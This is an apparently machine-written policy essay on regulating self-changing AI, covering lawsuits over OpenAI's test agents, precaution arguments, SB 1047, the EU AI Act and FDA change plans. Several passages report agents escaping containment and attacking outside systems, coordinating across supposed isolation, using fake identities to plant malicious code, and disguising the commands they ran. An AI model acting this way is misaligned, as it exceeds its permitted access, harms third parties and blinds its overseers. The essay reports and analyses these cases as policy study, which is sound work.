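On these grounds, the state does not have to prove some things that a private victim would, such as a defect at the time of sale or the amount of Hugging Face's losses. Florida chose differently when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, as well as public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). Those claims are better suited to a product already used by millions of people than to an experiment inside a laboratory.

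California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true. OpenAI could not have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face or find that particular flaw in Artifactory, but it could have expected that agents with strong hacking skills and fewer safeguards might attack outside computers if they got out. Their unpredictability was a reason to contain them better, just as a tiger's owner needs a stronger fence because nobody knows what the tiger will do.

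OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". An unprecedented attack can still be legally foreseeable, because a familiar risk can cause harm for the first time. The description does support OpenAI's case that a reasonable company would have thought such an attack unlikely in June. But even a small probability could have justified pausing the test if a pause was cheap. For example, if a pause cost $1 million and an attack would do $50 million of damage, Hand's formula would require a pause once the chance of an attack exceeded 2%.

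Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Pusateri added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

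This is a fair complaint to some extent, but it could backfire as a legal defence, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is easier to call foreseeable. Following common practice also doesn't prove reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few tug companies then supplied them. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

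The state also alleges deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. California says the company has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The court has not yet tested these allegations. The deception claim may be the safest part of the state's case, because it depends on what OpenAI knew and told people, and much less on what any agent was likely to do.

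Public nuisance is a less certain basis. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a ruling that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted while knowing its dangers. But in a 2021 opioid case, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case differs from both because the alleged danger comes from its own experiments, not from goods it sold. But Hugging Face is a single company, and California will have to show that the tests threatened a public right. The state argues that any product or service relying on a computer system or internet connection could be at risk.

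California wants court orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of separate violations. Court orders could still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge could respond to past harm by requiring better isolation of test environments or an automatic halt after certain alerts, which would then work like safety rules.

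### Asking a court to stop development

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Their suit asks for much more than California's does. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

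The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the development of superintelligence. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. The nonprofits are using a law about business conduct to seek a limit in advance, because the disaster they mainly want to prevent has not happened.

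The companies' warnings are good evidence that their executives foresaw a kind of harm, but weaker evidence of how likely that harm is. A judge normally needs more than a possible danger before forbidding an activity, and a company that warns about a remote risk may be acting out of caution. If courts treated every such warning as a reason to shut a company down, executives would have a strong incentive to stop giving warnings.

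The nonprofits also face obstacles that the attorney general does not. Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by letting an organisation rely on staff time diverted to fighting a practice that threatened its mission, as long as that spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits must also show that RSI breaks some other law or is unfair in itself. Californian judges can still decline to act under this statute when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, as a freeze on a whole line of research arguably would.

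In California's case, the judge would have particular failures to correct from the attack on Hugging Face, such as a known leak in the test environment and an alert that did not stop the test. In the nonprofits' case, the judge would have to decide which models count as new, what research may continue, how to check that the rest has stopped and when it may resume. That order would bind only the companies in the lawsuit, so a rival outside it could continue the research.

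## When it makes sense to act before there is proof of harm

The nonprofits want a judge to prevent a disaster that has not happened, which is usually a task for legislators. One reason for legislators to act early is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may escape lawsuits. Another is that money cannot repair some kinds of harm, even if every developer could pay in full and every victim sued.

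This argument has four premises: some harms are irreversible, a warning may come too late to prevent them, legislators can lift a limit later if it proves unnecessary, and the limit's drawbacks in the meantime are small enough to make it worth having. Anyone who accepts all four should favour an early limit, but there is a serious objection to each.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Much ordinary harm is irreversible in one sense. Deaths in car crashes are permanent, yet the state does not ban cars. Blocking a useful system can also do permanent harm, just as patients can die while regulators review a medicine that could have saved them. If the first premise covers all of these harms, it gives legislators no special reason to worry about AI.

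The argument for acting before there is proof has to rest on harms that are permanent and so large that society could not recover and do better next time. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), treats these two features separately. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, he recommends that they pay to keep the option of preventing it. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, he recommends special precautions against it.

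Few self-changing systems could do harm of this kind. A developer can delete a coding agent's bad note or restore last month's spam filter. But a developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied the weights, and might be unable to stop a system that had copied itself onto other people's computers. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. The first premise supports early limits on a few very capable systems, not on every program that learns.

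### Whether a warning would come first

If small accidents come before large ones, legislators can wait for the small ones and write rules based on what went wrong. Suppose a limit costs $10 billion and removes a 2% chance of an irreversible $1 trillion loss. The limit prevents an expected loss of $20 billion, so it is worth having. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that such a disaster would be preceded by a warning in time to prevent it. Waiting then leaves an expected loss of only $8 billion, so it is better than paying $10 billion for the limit.

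Legislators who wait still bear the cost of the limit if a warning comes, but this adds only 0.12 to the expected cost because it happens in 1.2% of cases (60% of 2%). If w is the chance of a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting is 20(1 − w) + 0.2w. This equals 10, the cost of acting at once, when w is about 50.5%. If w is lower, acting at once is better.

False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If legislators who waited later imposed the limit in a fifth of the cases where no disaster was coming, the expected loss from waiting would rise to about 10.1, slightly more than the loss from acting immediately.

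A warning helps only if a smaller accident happens first, someone notices and reports it, and legislators respond in time. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 51%, almost exactly the break-even point.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that smaller accidents do come first but are not reliably reported. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two others. In tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. The institute's security alert caught this. In the other, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did.

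Agents can also hide the warning signs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied from the Hugging Face attack, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. These seemed to be small and fairly obvious tests, but investigators might have missed better-disguised ones.

Sometimes the first accident is a disaster. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. As Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert, and no earlier test had revealed their mistake. The world survived, and the outcry helped lead to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The case for acting early is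 strongest when an accident would leave nobody able to respond in this way.

### Whether legislators can lift a limit later

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time its problems are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars when few people owned one, but few could have foreseen the traffic and smog.

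The internet is an example of the harm that can come from waiting to regulate. According to *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (Black and Murray, 2019), no Western government wanted to be the first to restrict a space that seemed to bring economic and civic benefits. By about 2010, a few large platforms had effectively taken control of much of it, and governments later rushed to pass laws making those platforms responsible for what happened there.

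Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. The benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, is called option value. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as giving something up now to stay flexible while new information arrives.

In the example above, suppose that the limit costs 1 a year, that any danger will have passed after ten years, and that researchers will know after three years whether the danger is real. Legislators could impose the limit now and lift it after three years if there is no danger. The limit would then cost a total of 3 in 98% of cases and 10 in the other 2%.

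| What legislators do | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never impose the limit | 20 |
| Keep it for all ten years | 10 |
| Wait, with a 60% chance of a timely warning | 8.1 |
| Impose it now and lift it after three years if there is no danger | 3.1 |

Acting early now leads to much smaller expected losses than waiting, even though a warning is as likely as before. But this depends on researchers learning whether the limit is needed while it is in force, and on legislators acting on what they learn. If the chance that legislators would lift an unnecessary limit were below about 27%, waiting would again lead to smaller expected losses.

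Laws often outlast their usefulness. Black and Murray blame a 1910 American law for creating AT&T's telephone monopoly, which the government did not break up until 1984. An expiry date helps because a limit then ends unless legislators vote to keep it.

Lifting a limit may also fail to restore what it stopped. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so even a pause that legislators meant to be short would probably lead to years of slow progress. This is a reasonable worry about an industry-wide pause, but not about a duty to retest a model after it changes, which would let developers keep working and investors keep funding them.

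Legislators can also prepare for a limit without imposing one yet. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,250 AI researchers, warns that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to slow the most advanced AI development, as Information Age reports in *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Building and testing a way to halt training would cost far less than halting it.

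### What an early limit can cost

The most obvious drawback of acting early is lost benefits. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) points out that restraint on AI means forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Restraint on nuclear weapons meant giving up little besides the weapons themselves. Koonin doubts that any government could hold back AI development for long when so many people would gain from it.

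An early rule may also rest on a wrong guess about the technology. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) criticises a draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring training data to be "free of errors and complete", which it considers incompatible with how machine learning works. It also argues that people cannot realistically oversee AI that produces too many results to check or acts faster than they can react. Before passing the Act, legislators softened the data rule to require error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". Lawmakers can correct a mistaken rule, but this is easier before companies have spent money complying with it.

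Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on liability. They describe "technology first, then regulation" as the normal approach, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. Black and Murray similarly find that governments usually require advance approval when a technology could cause widespread failures or "deep regret", for example by killing people. Unlike a spam filter, a system that helps build more capable successors might belong with these exceptions.

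Rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company earning $100 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Legislators can exempt small companies, but then they also exempt any dangerous system that a small company builds.

Finally, development may move elsewhere. Koonin argues that a laboratory could avoid strict supervision by relocating or publishing its models, and that slowing only Western companies would help less accountable rivals. Even a perfectly enforced national rule would not remove a danger that a foreign laboratory could also cause.

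These objections are much stronger against a ban than against lighter duties. Koonin wants American laboratories to give a government body confidential access to their test results and incident reports. Koonin also sees merit in letting officials require fixes before a crisis, which would itself be an ex ante limit.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should sometimes act before they have proof of harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require regulators to restrict a possibly dangerous activity until its proponents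 have shown that it is safe.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions but calls the strong ones "literally paralyzing" because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would have saved others. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A ban on AI that learns after release could block a security tool that learns to recognise new attacks. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk could neither allow the tool nor forbid it.

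Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily. For example, a death caused by a new drug may make the news, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if the drug had arrived a year earlier.

Sachs argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong precautionary principle requires companies to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, and to show that those products are safe enough. This avoids paralysis, because a regulator can still approve a risky product if its benefits are large enough. The principle would become a ban, however, if regulators demanded mathematical proof that an AI model was harmless, since nobody can yet provide such proof.

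Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. For self-changing systems, the laboratory experiments and the 2026 incidents are enough evidence to justify disclosure and retesting. They are much weaker evidence that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would end in catastrophe.

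### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to adopting an early limit in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on AI models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

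Under that version, before training a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before using the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning about them.

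Legislators later amended the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the final version would have required developers to submit their safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and asked for rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

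His first objection is a good one for self-changing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved by editing their own code, so a rule based on the computing power used in training would not have accounted for their gains.

Newsom's demand for evidence is a less convincing reason for the veto. The bill mainly required plans, tests and shutdown controls, and the tests would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours might have alerted the state to the takeover of the German wiki months earlier. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted by the California State Senate, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". California adopted a narrower law on large developers the following year.

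### Pascal's wager and "rogue" agents

Some critics reject the argument from irreversible harm altogether. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow describes a public discussion with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Bengio argued that it was irresponsible not to take precautions if there was any possibility that superhuman AI would do terrible things. Doctorow compares this to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because they might gain eternal happiness and would lose little if they were wrong.

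The argument for an early limit works only if the chance of disaster is high enough, whereas Pascal's argument works for any chance above zero because the reward is infinite. In the example above, if the chance of disaster were below 1%, the limit would cost more than the loss it prevented, even if no warning would ever come.

Some researchers think the danger is far above that level. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). This is a personal judgement. No single limit would remove the whole danger, but one that removed a fifth of a 10% risk would match the 2% in the example.

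Bengio's argument is more like Pascal's wager if it relies only on the possibility of disaster. Pascal's critics pointed out that a different god might punish the believers Pascal expected to be rewarded. wolajacy makes a similar reversal by arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. To choose between the two possibilities, legislators need to estimate how likely each one is and how much a particular limit would change that likelihood.

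Other critics would put different dangers first. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but also to understand the threat to humanity's survival as AI approaches human-level general intelligence. Choosing between the two has become less clear-cut since the attack on Hugging Face, because agents acting without permission are now an urgent problem too.

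Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software like a person and obscures important issues. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but not to dismiss the danger, since software can cause harm without bad intentions, just as a lorry with failed brakes can. Moody takes the incidents seriously, citing METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

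Doctorow also asks how people who make the wager would know that they had lost. He is asking about the trillions of dollars that companies are spending to build superhuman AI, but supporters of a limit should have to answer the question too. If every year without a disaster counts as proof that the limit is working, no evidence could ever justify ending it. Legislators could avoid this by specifying in the law which test results would lift the limit, and by letting it expire if nobody produces new evidence of danger.

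## Approving a system's future changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft already limit software that changes itself, before it hurts anyone. The simplest way is to freeze the system, so that the version in use is always the one they assessed. But a frozen system can't learn from new cases. The alternative is for regulators to approve a predetermined change plan, which describes the changes a system may undergo without a new approval. Similarly, a council might let a homeowner add a second floor at any time in the next five years, as long as the house stays below nine metres. Anything else, such as a third floor, would need new permission.

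### What the EU AI Act lets a system learn

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, covering matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, and systems with sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements.

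Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law then treats the changed system as "new" and requires a new assessment.

Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after sale, changes to it and its performance don't count as a substantial modification as long as the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining, where the provider defines beforehand which updates it will allow and how far performance may shift.

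Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It plans to retrain the software each month on recent hiring records and to keep the error rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other. A retraining that meets this standard needs no new assessment. If the company starts selling the software to decide which employees get promoted, it has changed the intended purpose and must have the software assessed again.

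For most kinds of sensitive use, including recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write a very broad plan and approve it without any outsider reading it first. Authorities can challenge the plan later, but in these cases the Act relies more on the provider's honesty than a true system of advance approval would.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from. A lender's software might wrongly reject applicants from one district. Because those applicants never get loans, the software never receives data showing that they would have repaid. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, for example by having staff review a random sample of rejections.

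Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Oversight is harder when a system changes itself, because an employee who learned its weaknesses in January may be watching for the wrong ones by June.

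Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still complies. For a learning system, this monitoring is how the provider would find out that the learning had gone beyond the provider's plan.

### When the EU rules start to apply

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

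Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to release a system early and then leave its design alone.

The exemption's meaning is less clear for a system that keeps learning. The AI Act's preamble treats a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification, and whether a change counts as one depends on what the provider planned in the first assessment. But an exempt system may never have had an assessment, so there may be no plan to compare its learning with. A regulator could argue that any learning that affects compliance ends the exemption, and a provider could reply that the design always included learning.

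### A credit agent that could make only listed changes

An experiment in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) suggests how a provider might use Article 43(4) for an AI agent. The simulated agent screens cases for a lender and flags those with suspicious owners. The design keeps the model's weights fixed and lets the agent change only its instructions, its use of tools and the checks it combines. In the simulation, every change came from a fixed list of possible edits. Akhtyamov argues that a provider could determine every possible change in advance by putting such a list, and the test for accepting an edit, in the technical documentation.

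In the simulation, a regulator reinterpreted the law, and the agent began to flag too many innocent cases. The system then tested proposed edits on past cases and accepted an edit only if it clearly reduced the targeted kind of error and introduced errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the agent had been getting right. Over 90 runs, it accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the accepted edits increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

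Akhtyamov then replaced this test with a simple check on whether visible errors had fallen. The system accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. Staff in the simulation reviewed every case the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so flagging fewer cases could reduce the visible errors even if the agent missed more. In 49 of the 90 runs, the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. This is a feedback loop like the lender's, because the agent's decisions determined which mistakes people saw.

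The stricter test worked only because people had first written the new interpretation as a rule and applied it to the old cases. When Akhtyamov left the old answers in place, the system rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly the correct change. Even with the new answers, it recovered in only five of ten runs in the hardest setting, because the correct change slightly exceeded the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% solved this.

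The experiment is good evidence for testing changes against complete past records, but weak evidence that the method would control a real agent. Simple programs proposed the edits in place of a real agent, and the list of edits always included the right one. A language model that wrote its own instructions could propose changes that nobody had listed. American banks have even less official guidance on this, because the model-risk guidance their regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

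### How the FDA approves changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed advance approval furthest. A medical device that kept learning could diverge from the version the FDA had reviewed, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Manufacturers could avoid this by freezing their software, but then needed a new application for each significant update. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving changes in advance, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

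Congress created a clear legal basis for approving changes to medical devices in advance when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. A manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows a plan the FDA has approved. The device must also be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer can't get a poor product approved by promising to improve it later. The FDA can require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

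The FDA calls these plans predetermined change control plans. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the changes the company wants to make. The Modification Protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that the protocol must include predefined acceptance criteria, so the company can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

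A company still needs a new application for a significant change that is not in the plan, or that it develops or tests differently from the protocol. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. The FDA expects changes made under a plan to keep the device within its intended use. The guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

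One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. The FDA approved its change plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the company later retrained the software under the plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

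The number of FDA-authorised AI medical devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That total includes devices without a change plan, so it indicates only how many products might use advance approval of changes.

### One retraining inside the plan and one outside it

Suppose a company sells a tool that checks adults' chest scans for lung disease. It catches 88% of patients who have the disease and clears 83% of those who don't. The company's plan lets it retrain the tool every three months on new scans of adults. An updated version must catch at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it. For each sex and each age group, it must perform no more than two percentage points worse than the previous version.

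The company retrains the tool on 6,000 new scans. The new version scores 90% and 84%, and its results are no more than one point worse for any group, so the company can release it without asking the FDA. If its detection rate among women with the disease had fallen by five points, the company would have had to keep the old version, despite the better average.

Next, the company retrains the tool to examine children, and in its own test the tool catches 93% of those with the disease. The company needs a new application for this change, because the FDA reviewed the tool only for adults and the plan sets no standard for children. Under the EU AI Act, the change would also be a substantial modification, because it changes the tool's intended purpose.

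The fixed minimum of 85% is essential to the plan. If the company only had to compare each update with the one before, every update could lose two points, and ten updates could reduce the share of patients the tool catches from 88% to 68%. The fixed minimum would stop this decline at the second update, when the share would fall to 84%.

### Why aircraft software does not learn in flight

Aviation regulators have stayed closer to the simpler method of freezing the software. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that learn before approval and stay fixed in operation. Engineers can retrain a model on the ground with flight data, but they must show that the new version is safe before aircraft use it.

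One reason for this caution is that testing alone can't show that aircraft software is safe enough. Regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of this from flying alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take 100 years. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing a fixed design. If the software learned in flight, the analysis would describe an older version, and two aircraft that left the factory identical might behave differently a year later.

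Learning in flight could still be useful. In the 2000s, NASA tested an F-15 whose software learned during the flight to compensate for simulated damage, though this was a research aircraft with a test pilot rather than a passenger airliner.

EASA's latest proposals widen the kinds of AI that aircraft could use. In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes these as the first step in a longer process, and they leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

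Neither step permits a system to learn in flight. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator and freeze it before it flies. Advanced automation refers to a system's autonomy rather than its ability to change itself.

### Where advance approval works and where it fails

Advance approval suits the lung tool because the tool has a narrow purpose. Everyone can agree on what a correct answer is, and the company can measure how often the tool gives one.

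Slow change matters too, partly because frequent testing makes lucky passes more likely. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a company tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A company that updates its tool four times a year can use fresh test data each time, but an agent that edits itself every hour would soon run out.

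Advance approval suits general-purpose agents much less well. An office agent may book flights and draft contracts, so no single test can measure whether a change improved it. A plan also protects only against the problems its author thought to test for. The saved notes that made Shao's coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests could have passed a plan that tested only coding.

The law also assumes that a change happens at a definite time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Commission's general test for when a software update makes a product legally new. The update must alter the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate and create a new hazard or increase the risk, and someone must then supply the product or put it into use. An agent that gradually builds up memories may never have an update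 of this kind. If its error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, no single day's change looks important, but after 200 days the rate is ten points higher. To detect the increase, a regulator would need to compare the agent with the version originally assessed.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the AI Act's requirements. The digital omnibus has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 for sensitive uses. They will not apply to many agents, because coding assistants and general office agents are usually not high-risk under the Act.

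Recursive self-improvement (RSI) fits the method worst. A plan for RSI would have to describe a model that nobody has designed yet, whereas a plan for the lung tool describes a better version of the same tool. The plan's acceptance tests might stop working when they mattered most, since the successor could have abilities that the tests were not built to measure. Reviewing each successor separately would be slow. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, while Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

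The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would not cover most of this work, because writing code to train new models is not a listed high-risk use and the Act generally exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models are more relevant.

A regulator could still approve some of an agent's future changes in advance. It might let the agent edit its notes and tools but not its permissions, its safety tests or the program that accepts its edits. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent automatically when its behaviour drifts past a set limit. These measures would make it possible to find and undo a harmful change, but not to predict what the agent will do.

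### Regulation that changes with the system

Another response is to let the rules change as evidence comes in. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, propose that companies pay a financial guarantee into a fund before they put a high-risk AI product on the market. The amount would depend on the risk, which independent experts would estimate in advance. The experts would then collect data on what the product does in the real world.

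Voeneky and Schmidt would add the guarantee to permits and liability, because both have failed before. Permits did not prevent the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX or stop carmakers from cheating on diesel emissions tests. Lawsuits may not deter a company that can avoid paying by going bankrupt.

The proposal suits self-changing systems better than a fixed list of permitted changes, because nobody has to foresee each change. If the experts found that an agent had become riskier, the state could demand a larger guarantee before letting it keep running. A company that stood to lose its guarantee would also have more reason to be careful.

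But a guarantee of several hundred million dollars would keep most start-ups out of the market, including those with safe products. To set a fair amount, the experts would need to estimate how likely an unfamiliar system was to cause harm, a problem insurers also face. And if the harm were irreversible, the fund could only compensate survivors.

Supervised trials could supply some of the missing evidence. The digital omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under supervision. The sandbox could include agents that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials could watch how an agent's memory and tools changed over several months, then decide which changes to allow without further approval. A trial would reveal less about rare failures, or about how an agent's behavior might change once it had more users and wider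 permissions.

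## Assessment and disclosure duties for the largest developers

Regulators can require a developer to study the risks of a successor model, publish a plan for managing them and follow it, even if they can't describe the model in advance. Under this kind of law, developers write their own safety rules and are fined for breaking them, but the regulator doesn't set specific safety standards. Three American states have passed such laws, and the EU has a stricter version.

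### Who California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

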